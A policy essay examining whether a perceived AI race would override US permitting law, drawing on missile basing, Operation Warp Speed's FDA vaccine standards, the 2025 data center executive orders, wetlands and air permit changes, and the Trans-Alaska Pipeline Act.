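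Reagan gave his own reasons in November 1982, when he proposed packing 100 of the missiles closely together near Cheyenne, Wyoming. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper and the Protestors* reported that he called hiding the missiles "a fundamentally sound" idea but said it had become too expensive, at $40 billion to $50 billion against $26.4 billion for the new plan. He also cited the water and land westerners would lose, and the social disruption and environmental damage they would face. He was defending a cheaper replacement, so he had reason to dwell on the old plan's faults.

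His praise for the principle suggests that strategy was not his main objection, although other critics thought the shelters pointless because the Soviet Union could build more warheads. Party politics made the change easier. Carter had chosen the desert plan, and both states had voted heavily for Reagan, so Reagan could please his supporters by abandoning his opponent's project.

Reagan remained firm toward the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service, his new basing plan was part of a comprehensive proposal on American strategic forces. He wanted the MX missiles, but not enough to insist on basing them in that desert. Congress also rejected the Cheyenne plan, and the Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming, where it already had the land and residents already lived near missiles.

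### What the defense rationale bought

The defense label helped the popular Interstate program get funding, and builders had about ten years before Congress gave their opponents strong federal rights. During that time, the states could generally overcome opposition from scattered landowners and poor neighborhoods. They had much more trouble with a city whose consent they needed, and later with residents who could sue a federal official. Legal obstacles grew despite the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

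The missile programs had a stronger claim to urgency than the Interstate highways and faced fewer legal obstacles, yet their original siting plans lasted only about 18 months for Sentinel and 25 months for the MX. The opponents who mattered were voters whom a president or senator did not want to lose. Counting only permits and lawsuits would therefore understate the opposition a project can face, because people without a legal veto may still get its funding or location changed.

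Opponents of Sentinel could put pressure on Congress, which had to approve its budget each year, and this worked. A private data center does not need that approval, but its neighbors can often oppose it through a zoning vote or a state permit, which the Army's neighbors could not do.

Shulman could fairly object that none of these presidents faced the choice he has in mind, because none believed that giving up one particular site would lose the Cold War. Eisenhower could leave a gap in a highway, Nixon could use missile fields instead of suburbs, and Reagan could use old silos. These cases are evidence that a long and dangerous rivalry is not enough to override local resistance, but they don't show what a president would do about a site that seemed irreplaceable, with only months to spare.

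## Which rules give way in an emergency? Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to develop and manufacture vaccines. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ones ready by January 2021. No company could distribute a vaccine without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a part of HHS. The president appoints the FDA commissioner and can dismiss them, which makes the agency more exposed to White House pressure than most bodies that can block a project.

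### Overlapping steps and early production

Vaccine developers normally test a candidate in sequence, first on animals, then on fewer than 100 people to check its safety (phase 1), then on up to a few hundred (phase 2), and finally on a much larger group to see whether it works (phase 3). The Warp Speed companies overlapped these steps. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that all five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 data, which would normally have taken six months. At least half of the six companies began testing people before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology.

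The government also took on the financial risk of starting large-scale production while the trials were running. A company spending its own money has reason to wait, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It made production awards for six candidates between July and November, according to a later GAO report. The FDA authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 11, 210 days after the program began, and Moderna's a week later.

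Much of this acceleration required no change in the law. The companies had been waiting between steps partly to avoid wasting money, and the government removed that reason by paying. Comparing Warp Speed with the years that vaccines usually take would therefore exaggerate how much legal delay the government removed. Related Digital similarly risked wasting money at Saline when it broke ground before it had a wastewater permit.

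### Rules that officials relaxed

The largest concession was over liability. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 created a compensation program and lets the health secretary protect the makers, distributors and providers of emergency medical products from lawsuits over injuries, except in cases of willful misconduct. Secretary Alex Azar issued a declaration for COVID-19 on March 10, 2020, two months before Warp Speed began.

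The declaration, as Azar and his successors amended it, also displaced state law. States normally decide what pharmacists may do, but under HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024), which reprints the whole declaration, a state cannot stop licensed pharmacists who meet certain conditions from giving COVID-19 vaccines. More than 14 years before the declaration, Congress had given the HHS secretary the power to override state law by publishing a notice.

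Officials also moved vaccine companies ahead of other buyers in suppliers' queues. By December 2020 they had put priority ratings on 18 of the companies' supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which the government also used for energy in 2026. One factory had been waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. A rating moves one buyer forward by moving others back, so it can help a few favored projects more than a whole industry.

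Federal purchasing rules mattered less because the Defense Department bought several of the vaccines through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of those rules. Congress had authorized such agreements long before the pandemic.

In these cases, Congress had already written the exception, and officials only had to use it. The people who stood to lose were also hard to organize. Someone injured by a vaccine in 2021 did not know in March 2020 that the right to sue would matter to them.

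### A faster route to market

The government used emergency use authorization in place of licensing, the ordinary form of approval. This lets the FDA allow an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency, on less evidence than a license requires. The power took its broad modern form in the Project BioShield Act of 2004. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, lists that act among the laws that followed the September 11 attacks. Before 2020, the FDA had used emergency authorization for only one vaccine, against anthrax. Emergency authorization bypassed the licensing rule but left it in force, and the FDA expected companies to apply for a license later.

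The FDA had to judge how much evidence was enough, and it did not always resist pressure. In August 2020, government scientists doubted the evidence for convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. President Trump accused the FDA of stalling. Commissioner Stephen Hahn phoned him on August 22 to say a decision was near or already made, and the FDA authorized the treatment the next day, just before the Republican convention. Hahn misstated the data at a press conference and later apologized. This account comes from the 2022 findings of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel that interviewed Hahn. The panel also found that the FDA withdrew its authorization of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump had promoted, and refused to restore it despite a campaign from inside the White House.

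### Trials and follow-up

Companies still had to show that a vaccine worked in a large randomized trial, which assigns people at random to get either the vaccine or a placebo. The first two vaccines were about 95% effective in their trials.

The FDA also kept a safety follow-up period but shortened it. An application for a license typically includes at least six months of data on every participant after the last dose. For emergency authorization, the FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months or more after their last dose. Most side effects appear within about six weeks, according to GAO. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's vaccine division, described two months as "reasonably aggressive, but not too conservative." The White House wanted to shorten the period further.

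The two months mattered politically because the presidential election was on November 3. For half of the participants to have 60 days of follow-up by then, they needed their second dose by September 4. Pfizer gave its doses 21 days apart and Moderna 28, so half of the volunteers needed their first dose by August 14 in Pfizer's trial and by August 7 in Moderna's. Moderna had started its large trial on July 27, which would have left it 11 days to vaccinate half of its volunteers. The FDA would then have needed time to review the results. Unlike Saline's wastewater permit, the follow-up rule directly affected how soon the project could finish.

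### The dispute of October 2020

The FDA sent its draft standard to HHS and the White House in September. From about the middle of the month, officials in Azar's office questioned the timeline and the scientific reasons for it. On September 23 Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, told Hahn that the White House would not approve the two-month requirement, according to WABE's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment*. Trump called the standard "a political move" at a press conference that day. A press account in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) describes calls in which Meadows, Trump and his son-in-law Jared Kushner urged Hahn to speed up emergency authorizations.

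On October 5, a senior official confirmed that the White House had blocked the document, arguing that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* (2020). Two other officials disputed this, telling reporters that the document had simply gone through review, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020).

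The FDA got around the delay by including its advice to vaccine makers in the briefing papers it had to give its outside vaccine advisers for their public meeting on October 22. It published the papers on the morning of October 6, with five pages of the advice, including the two-month standard, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming out but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows phoned to say that the White House now approved the formal guidance. Trump complained on Twitter of "just another political hit job," according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020).

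The FDA applied the standard to both vaccines it authorized in December. This probably caused little delay. Even if the FDA had authorized a vaccine the day before the election, it would have done so only 39 days earlier than it did. Companies also had few doses to distribute at first. By the end of January 2021 they had released 63.7 million, about a fifth of the program's goal.

### Why the standard survived

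The standard had little legal protection. The guidance was nonbinding, and Trump could have replaced Hahn. The FDA could still refuse to authorize a vaccine that lacked the data, but a new commissioner might have accepted less data.

The manufacturers had more to lose from a weak standard than from a slow one. Healthy people will take a new vaccine only if they trust it, and in a poll around the start of September, 78% of Americans worried that politics rather than science was driving the approval process. On September 8 the chief executives of nine companies promised to apply only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective, as Dyer (2020) reported in the medical journal BMJ. The pledge did not mention two months and left companies free to apply before their trials had finished, but signing it made it harder for any of them to support the White House. Pfizer,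 the only company that might have applied before the election, had not objected to the FDA's standard, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines* (2020).

The FDA had also told each developer what it wanted before the White House blocked the document, so withholding publication did not keep that information from the companies. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had joined Pfizer's board, said he could recall few fights that had stirred up so much politics for "so little actual practical effect," BioPharma Dive reported.

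Experts outside the government made it more embarrassing for the agency to back down. Gottlieb and six other former commissioners publicly accused the administration of damaging the agency's credibility. Some advisers thought at their October 22 meeting that even two months might be too short, according to Citeline's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020). Hahn told the House panel that he had opposed changes because the press would report them and the public would trust the vaccines less. His mistake over plasma may also have made him more careful. The agency gave way on plasma but held firm on vaccines within seven weeks, so presidential pressure alone does not decide what a federal agency will do.

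A data center developer has much less reason to defend the rules that slow it down. A customer renting computing power gains nothing from a thorough wetlands review. The closest parallel is probably the grid study, since a developer whose campus overloads the local grid could lose its own power. Race pressure may therefore remove environmental and zoning reviews more easily than technical checks the developer also needs.

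### Whether the old rules came back

Robert Higgs, an economist, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergencies enlarge government permanently. After a crisis, governments give up only some of their new powers, and the laws they passed for it remain available for the next one. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a statute from the First World War. In permitting, the danger is that officials keep using an emergency waiver after the emergency has ended.

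The pandemic measures ended at very different times:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | January 2020 | May 11, 2023, after 13 renewals |
| Emergency authorization of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines | December 2020 | August 27, 2025 |
| Emergency authorizations for COVID-19 medical devices | 2020 | Due to end December 26, 2026 |
| Emergency authorizations for COVID-19 drugs and biological products | 2020 | Due to end June 29, 2027 |
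| Protection from lawsuits under the PREP Act | March 2020 | Extended to December 31, 2029 |

HHS is slowly closing the faster route to market that it opened for COVID-19 products. In June 2026 it decided that it no longer needed the remaining emergency use authorizations because approved treatments were widely available, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). Companies that still depend on an authorization have to apply for ordinary approval. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that ending the authorizations would reassure the public that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted," according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

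Some rules for vaccines became stricter than they had been before the emergency. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) explains that the agency withdrew the authorizations partly because licensed vaccines were available and immunity was widespread, and that safety was not the reason. But the licenses covered only people aged 65 and over and younger people at high risk. Kennedy said he had also kept a promise to demand placebo-controlled trials, according to RAPS (2025). He had been a prominent critic of vaccines long before he took office, so the stricter rules probably came more from a change of leadership than from the end of the emergency.

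The protection from lawsuits fits Higgs's account better. In May 2023, as the public health emergency ended, HHS changed the declaration so that much of its coverage no longer required an emergency to be in force. In December 2024 it extended the declaration by five years, to 2029, saying that COVID-19 still posed "a credible risk" of a future emergency. Almost any lasting disease could meet that test. By then the declaration also covered pharmacists who give seasonal flu shots and routine childhood vaccines. Even so, the protection is not permanent, and a secretary could end it before 2029.

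Emergency statutes outlast the crises that prompt them. Congress passed BioShield after one crisis, and in the next, officials relied on the power it had broadened. HHS used that power again in 2026, issuing a new declaration to prepare for attacks on American forces with chemical, biological or other agents, according to ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization* (2026). If Congress wrote a similar emergency exception into permitting law, a later president could use it for projects that Congress never considered.

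Restoring a waived rule also achieves less for construction than for medicine. Once the FDA returns to its ordinary standard, each new vaccine has to meet it. But if a state waives its air permit for a gigawatt campus and restores the rule two years later, the campus may already be running. The rule would then return too late for anyone who wanted the permit to delay the project.

### A virus instead of a rival

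Warp Speed was mainly a race against a disease, though countries also competed for prestige. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 without waiting for a large trial, and the United States did not do the same. But American leaders had little reason to fear that an earlier Russian vaccine would give Russia a lasting military or economic advantage, so the race pressure was much weaker than in the AI case.

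Everyone could also see the emergency. By early February 2021, 449,020 Americans had died, and unemployment was nearly twice its level before the pandemic. Leaders who fear losing an AI race have to persuade others with forecasts, which may make waivers harder to get. But prominent press coverage of the FDA's decisions during the pandemic helped protect the two-month standard. A state official who quietly shortens a wetlands review for a data center will usually face much less scrutiny.

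In 2020, the power to block a vaccine belonged mostly to one federal agency, which judged medical evidence. Warp Speed also needed more factory space, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw some of the construction. But GAO identified the main obstacles to production as limited factory capacity, scarce supplies and a shortage of skilled workers, and none of these gave a township or a state utility commission the power to block the work.

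## Are the 2025 executive orders a sign of erosion?

In 2025 two American presidents ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers. Both said the country was competing with foreign rivals for leadership in AI. Their orders, and how agencies responded, are the most direct evidence so far of how the pressure of an AI race affects permitting law in peacetime.

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. On January 20, Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. In Executive Order 14154, signed the same day, he began to dismantle the government-wide rules for NEPA reviews. On May 23 he signed four orders on nuclear power, and on July 23 he signed Executive Order 14318, which covers data center permits and revokes Biden's order.

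The nuclear orders probably matter least to a race that could be decided within a few years, because a reactor takes years to build even if it is licensed faster. In Executive Order 14300, Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In Executive Order 14299, he told the Energy Department to start designating AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities.

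### What Biden wanted in return

Biden wanted to lease federal land for "frontier" data centers, which could train AI models about as good as the best in existence. In his order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he described competitors who were already "racing to take the lead." The Defense and Energy Departments were each to look for at least three sites by the end of February 2025 and choose developers by June 30. The goal was to issue every construction permit by the end of the year so that the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

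That left about six months for permits. Biden did not change the law, but he hoped to shorten NEPA reviews by assigning staff to them and preparing one general study of data centers that later reviews could reuse. He also attached conditions that Trump later dropped.

| | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | New clean power to match each site's use hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other sources that can run on demand |
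| Money | Developers pay for leases, environmental reviews and grid upgrades | The Commerce Department arranges loans, grants or tax incentives |
| AI safety | Developers work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating their models | No requirement |
| Neighbors | Preference for communities that want a data center, and plans to keep electricity bills from rising | No requirement |
| Workers | Preference for developers with high labor standards | No requirement |
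| Reach | Mainly federal sites | Federal sites, plus federal reviews of large projects elsewhere |

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) dismissed Biden's conditions as "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements." That description leaves out the model evaluations and the security standards for protecting AI models from theft.

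The two presidents gave similar reasons for hurrying but disagreed about what to require of developers. Belief in a race therefore does not determine how many conditions a government will impose. For someone who hopes regulatory delays will leave more time for safety work, the loss of the evaluations may matter more than a faster wetlands permit, because they would have tied the use of federal land directly to AI safety. But the evaluations were a condition of a lease and had never been part of ordinary permitting law, and Biden's order lasted only 190 days.

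One of its aims returned in a weaker form in July 2026, when Trump promoted a voluntary pledge to protect households from the costs of data centers. Rowe (2026) reported in *WATCH LIVE* that Trump was expected to announce the signatures of 23 governors.

### What Order 14318 does

Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for AI. The order then offers help to "qualifying projects." A project can qualify in any of four ways:

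1. Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
2. It adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
3. It protects national security.
4. The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy selects it.

A data center that meets the definition has already passed the 100-megawatt test. The $500 million test therefore matters mainly for the supporting projects the order also covers, such as gas pipelines, power plants and chip factories.

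Agencies had 10 days to identify existing categorical exclusions that might help these projects avoid detailed NEPA studies. They also had to create new ones with the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA. Farber doubts that data centers can meet the legal test for a new exclusion.

The order also makes it easier to accept federal money without a NEPA review. Agencies must presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give them enough control over the project to require a review. The developer of a $2 billion data center could therefore borrow $990 million from the government without the loan triggering a review. If the project also needed a federal wetlands permit, that permit could still trigger one.

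A 2015 law known as FAST-41 lets a federal permitting council publish a schedule of reviews for some projects. Officials may be more reluctant to miss a public deadline, but the schedule doesn't change the standard a project must meet. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to loosen its regulations where the law allows, the Army Corps of Engineers to review its wetlands permits, and several departments to offer land.

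The order does not override state permits or zoning decisions. When New York became the first state to freeze large data centers, in July 2026, Trump demanded that it reverse the decision at once. Governor Kathy Hochul refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*).

### The end of the government-wide NEPA rules

From 1978 until 2025, CEQ's regulations governed how every federal agency carried out NEPA. CEQ had based its authority to issue them partly on a 1977 order by President Carter, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. CEQ announced in February 2025 that it would remove the regulations, and finalized the removal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It had received about 108,000 comments, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

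NEPA is still in force, but each agency now follows its own procedures. In September 2025, CEQ advised agencies to consider only the action under review, according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*. They need not study other projects that are separate in time or place. An agency considering a data center's wetlands permit might therefore leave out the effects of a distant gas plant that will power the data center.

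AI seems to have had little to do with CEQ's decision to rescind its NEPA regulations. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that CEQ had no authority to issue binding regulations, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains. Many agencies had published their new procedures by early July 2025, about three weeks before Trump signed the data center order. The change doesn't help a private campus like Saline's that needs no major federal approval.

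### Air permits

EPA's changes could reach further, because states issue most air permits under programs that have to meet federal minimum requirements. If EPA lowers those minimums, states may require less of permit applicants but don't have to.

*Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes several steps the agency had taken in that direction by September 2026. In May it proposed letting developers do more construction before they have an air permit. It also proposed dropping the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller pollution sources, leaving those to state and local regulators. In July it issued guidance that power plants not connected to the grid are generally outside the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

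EPA was also considering whether to treat some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment, which would make them easier to permit. Elon Musk's company xAI was already in court, partly over whether the temporary turbines at its data centers near the Tennessee-Mississippi border counted as mobile equipment. A new rule would come too late to help xAI start those turbines, but it might reduce the legal risk for later developers who take the same approach.

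Building before the permit arrives would have saved no time at Saline, where the developer did not need the waiver it had received, but it could save months where regulators take longer. It could also make a refusal less likely, because refusing a permit after the walls are up would leave the company with an expensive building it could not use.

The proposal on public participation might matter even more to opponents. Harder cites a Texas permit that limits the developer VoltaGrid to 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the local major-source threshold of 50. A state that wanted data centers badly enough could use the new freedom to avoid a public hearing like the one New Mexico ordered for Project Jupiter.

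In October 2026, some of EPA's measures were guidance already in effect and others were still proposals (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*). EPA maintains that it is changing the procedure, not the pollution limits. The construction proposal gives developers no new right to start building early until EPA makes it final.

### Wetlands permits

The clearest examples of data centers avoiding federal review come from wetlands law. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reported on a Politico analysis of 95 Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. The analysis found that at least 26 data centers were being built in streams and wetlands with streamlined permits, and that dozens more had no federal wetlands permit.

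An Amazon-backed data center near Canton, Ohio, received one of the streamlined permits. Krista Meredith, who lives nearby, learned about the data center when construction equipment was already on the land. In August 2025, the Corps had issued the only federal permit the project needed, with no opportunity for public comment.

In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a site for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had applied for a wetlands permit. After EPA told regulators in 2025 to read the Clean Water Act more narrowly, the developers concluded that federal law no longer covered the wetlands on their land and withdrew the application. This also removed a possible reason for a NEPA review. It is the best example of a named data center that avoided a federal permit partly because of a Trump administration action. It is less certain that the site will open sooner, since the permit may not have been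 holding up the opening.

The main cause, however, was a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that reduced the number of streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. The case was not about AI, and the ruling also helps builders of houses and oil pipelines.

By comparison, the Corps did little in response to Order 14318. It renewed its nationwide permits, which approve whole classes of work in advance, and added data centers to the examples of commercial buildings covered by Nationwide Permit 39. Data centers had already been eligible, according to the law firm Troutman's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026), and the Corps said the new set of permits had "no major changes from 2021." The environmental group NRDC nevertheless called the change a "new shortcut" in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*. The permit also covers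 only projects that destroy half an acre or less, and Saline's developer needed to destroy about nine acres.

### Federal sites

A president should be able to move fastest on federal land, since county zoning mostly doesn't apply there. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) summarizes a news report that describes overcoming local opposition as one of the administration's aims.

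The government acquired some of this land for earlier races, including sites at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, where it enriched uranium during the Cold War. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a data center at Portsmouth, and in July it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at Paducah, with its own gas plant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said such projects would "ensure the United States wins the A.I. race," according to the Associated Press's *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). Cleanup from decades of nuclear work was still under way at both sites.

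Progress elsewhere was slower. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the government chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own power (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, where the Army took its first land in 1942, the Department of Energy promoted two sites in October 2025. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department later turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky and did not accept the proposals it had requested.

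Under Biden's timetable, construction would have begun by January 1, 2026. More than six months after that date, Amentum had no lease. Removing the county's veto did not produce a data center quickly, because the government still had to find a developer, agree on terms and deal with old contamination.

### The Defense Production Act determinations

On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under the Defense Production Act, covering coal, oil, natural gas, grid equipment and large energy projects generally. In the last of these, the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), Trump lists permitting among the activities "essential to the national defense" and names "regulatory delays" as one reason industry cannot build quickly enough.

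The determination lets the Energy Department buy things, promise to buy them, and give companies financial support, but it does not let defense needs override permitting law. Trump also waived some legal requirements, but only the Act's own conditions for using this power. The department could perhaps help a developer pay for a permit application, but it could not approve the permit on a state's behalf.

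The source of the money was also unclear. *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, pointed to whatever remained of a $1 billion appropriation. The Defense Department had asked for $30.4 billion for the following year, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided for the current year.

The determination on grid equipment may speed up AI more, because shortages of transformers and circuit breakers can delay even a site that has every permit. FAS also reports that a March 2026 order gave the Energy Department power to prioritize some energy contracts over others, as officials had done for vaccine supplies in 2020.

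The determinations were at most partly a response to an AI race. Biden had issued similar ones in June 2022, including one for transformers and other grid components. Trump signed his while the war with Iran was raising oil and gas prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs orders to boost domestic energy production via Defense Production Act* (2026). The law firm Foley's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the administration justified the coal determination partly by AI's need for electricity.

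### Did the race cause these changes?

At the signing of Order 14318, Trump said the United States had started the AI race and was "going to win it," CIO Dive reported. But he might have made many of the same changes even if China had no AI industry.

| Change | Where it came from | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| End of government-wide NEPA rules | A January 2025 energy order, after a 2024 court ruling | No |
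| Fewer wetlands permits | A 2023 Supreme Court ruling and EPA's 2025 reading of it | No |
| Data centers named in Nationwide Permit 39 | Requests during the public comment period | Partly, since the Corps added drug factories too |
| Acid Rain Program guidance | EPA, to promote data centers | Mostly |
| Data centers on federal sites | Biden's order, then Trump's | Yes |
| Defense Production Act determinations | The energy emergency | No |

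General deregulation best explains the largest legal changes. In August 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, Trump ordered officials to look for changes to the NEPA regulations, and CEQ narrowed them in 2020. His second administration loosened rules for other industries as well. *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration moved on the same day to exempt data center power plants from the acid rain rules and rocket launches from environmental review.

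Lobbying is harder to separate from race pressure because companies cited the race when they lobbied, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025. An official who gave them what they wanted might have feared China, wanted to please an important industry, or both. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Harder that it supports faster federal permitting. The change to the Corps permit gave data centers no new eligibility, so it looks like a small favor to companies that had asked for clarity.

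Rising demand for electricity could also have led to some of these measures without a foreign rival. Any president would have reason to worry about shortages and higher bills, and could respond by speeding up power plants and buying transformers.

The strongest evidence that the race mattered is that presidents from opposing parties both wanted to put AI data centers on federal land and cited foreign competition. The Energy Department asked companies for ideas in April 2025, before Order 14318 and while Biden's order was still in force, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The effort continued after the change of government, even though Biden's clean power rules and AI evaluations were ended.

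### Blocking wind and solar power

Federal officials made wind and solar power harder to build even though gas turbines were scarce. If winning the race had been the administration's overriding aim, it would have wanted electricity from almost any source.

Trump suspended new federal approvals for wind projects on January 20, 2025, the same day he declared an energy emergency. His emergency order defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or sunlight. On July 15, eight days before Trump signed the data center order, the Interior Department required its secretary's office to review the department's decisions on wind and solar projects. In December a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the suspension of wind approvals.

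Two weeks later, the Interior Department halted five offshore wind projects already under construction, citing national security. One was Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind, designed to produce up to 2.6 gigawatts. Virginia has the country's largest concentration of data centers. A federal judge let work on the project resume in January 2026.

Officials could answer that AI data centers need power around the clock. The energy supplies listed in Order 14318 can all run on demand, and Trump complained in the April determination about an "intermittent" energy supply. This is a reasonable argument for building gas plants or batteries as well, but a poor one for stopping a nearly finished wind farm, because every hour of wind power leaves more gas generation available for other customers, including data centers.

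The simplest explanation for the obstruction is that the administration disliked wind and solar power and that winning the AI race was not important enough to change its mind. Deregulation doesn't explain it, since officials were adding reviews. Lobbying by technology companies doesn't explain it either, since they needed the electricity and many had climate commitments.

Race pressure in 2025 and 2026 was therefore probably well below the level Shulman has in mind. It also did not consistently lead officials to remove obstacles to building. The same officials who wanted faster permits for gas plants used federal approvals to delay other power plants, and in Virginia a court let the builders continue.

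### How much this counts as erosion

One argument that the orders show early erosion is that agencies moved to let developers build earlier and to require less public notice in 2025, when the country had no wartime mobilization and no emergency as visible as COVID-19. Michael Gerrard, an environmental law scholar at Columbia University, told Harder that Trump was attempting "a wholesale bypass of environmental law." Agencies also made some of the changes through guidance, which they can issue quickly and with little publicity. If agencies would do this much while leaders were still weighing the AI race against other goals, they might do far more when leaders feared losing it.

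Permitting law can also begin to erode without being repealed. The Clean Water Act was still in force for the residents near Canton, but they had no chance to comment on the permit. Opponents can use a hearing or a lawsuit only if they hear about a project in time. A president who wanted fewer obstacles to projects could therefore remove many of them by reducing public notice, which attracts less attention than taking away opponents' power to block a project.

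However, the main statutes remain, and the next president could reverse many of these steps, though not completely, because the 2024 court ruling would make binding government-wide rules hard to restore and buildings approved in the meantime would stay. CEQ rewrote its NEPA regulations under Trump in 2020 and under Biden in 2022 and 2024, then withdrew them in 2025. This looks more like a familiar struggle between the parties than a collapse of permitting law under pressure from a rival. Supporters of faster permitting were also still asking Congress for further changes, and a bill was awaiting a House vote in late November 2026.

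Local opposition increased over the same period. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports polling in which the share of Americans who would oppose a data center near their home rose from 42% to 71% in a year. Delays caused by a hostile county could exceed the time a developer saves on a federal permit.

The evidence suggests that the 2025 executive orders are only a limited sign of erosion. Federal permitting constraints did weaken, mainly through faster procedures and a narrower Clean Water Act, but most of the weakening had causes other than the AI race. It is therefore better evidence of how long permits take in ordinary times than of how long they would take if leaders believed the race was decisive.

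The difference affects how we measure durability. In the earlier example, durability was 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If general deregulation cuts the ordinary delay from 12 months to 9 and leaves the race case at 2, durability rises to 2 ÷ 9, or about 22%, even though nobody has gained any time for safety work. If deregulation also used up shortcuts that leaders would otherwise have saved for a race, the ratio could rise further, even though the law would be weaker in every year except the race year, which matters most.

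## Would Congress and the courts let permitting law be set aside?

Executive orders can use only the powers that Congress has granted. A president who thought the country was losing a decisive race could ask Congress for more power, or act first and hope judges would accept urgency as a reason. Presidents have done both, usually over energy or defense.

### One pipeline, and a board for many projects

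In 1968 oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast. They wanted to build an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez, much of it across federal land. Environmental groups sued under NEPA, which was only a few months old, and in April 1970 a federal judge halted the project. The Interior Department spent about two years on an impact statement. In February 1973 an appeals court blocked the pipeline again, this time because it needed a wider strip of federal land than a 1920 law allowed. The court did not decide whether the impact statement was good enough, so opponents could have kept litigating even after Congress allowed a wider strip.

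Congress solved both problems in the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act. It allowed the wider strip and declared that the pipeline needed no further action under NEPA. It also barred lawsuits except for constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their authority under the new act, and opponents had to file both within 60 days.

The NEPA exemption survived the Senate on July 17, 1973, only because Vice President Agnew broke a 49–49 tie. The Senate passed the whole bill that day by 77 to 20, and the House passed its own version in August by 356 to 60. Arab oil producers began their embargo against the United States in October. In November the House approved the final text by 361 to 14 and the Senate by 80 to 5, and President Nixon signed it on November 16. The embargo probably hurried the November votes, but the exemption had already survived its closest vote in July.

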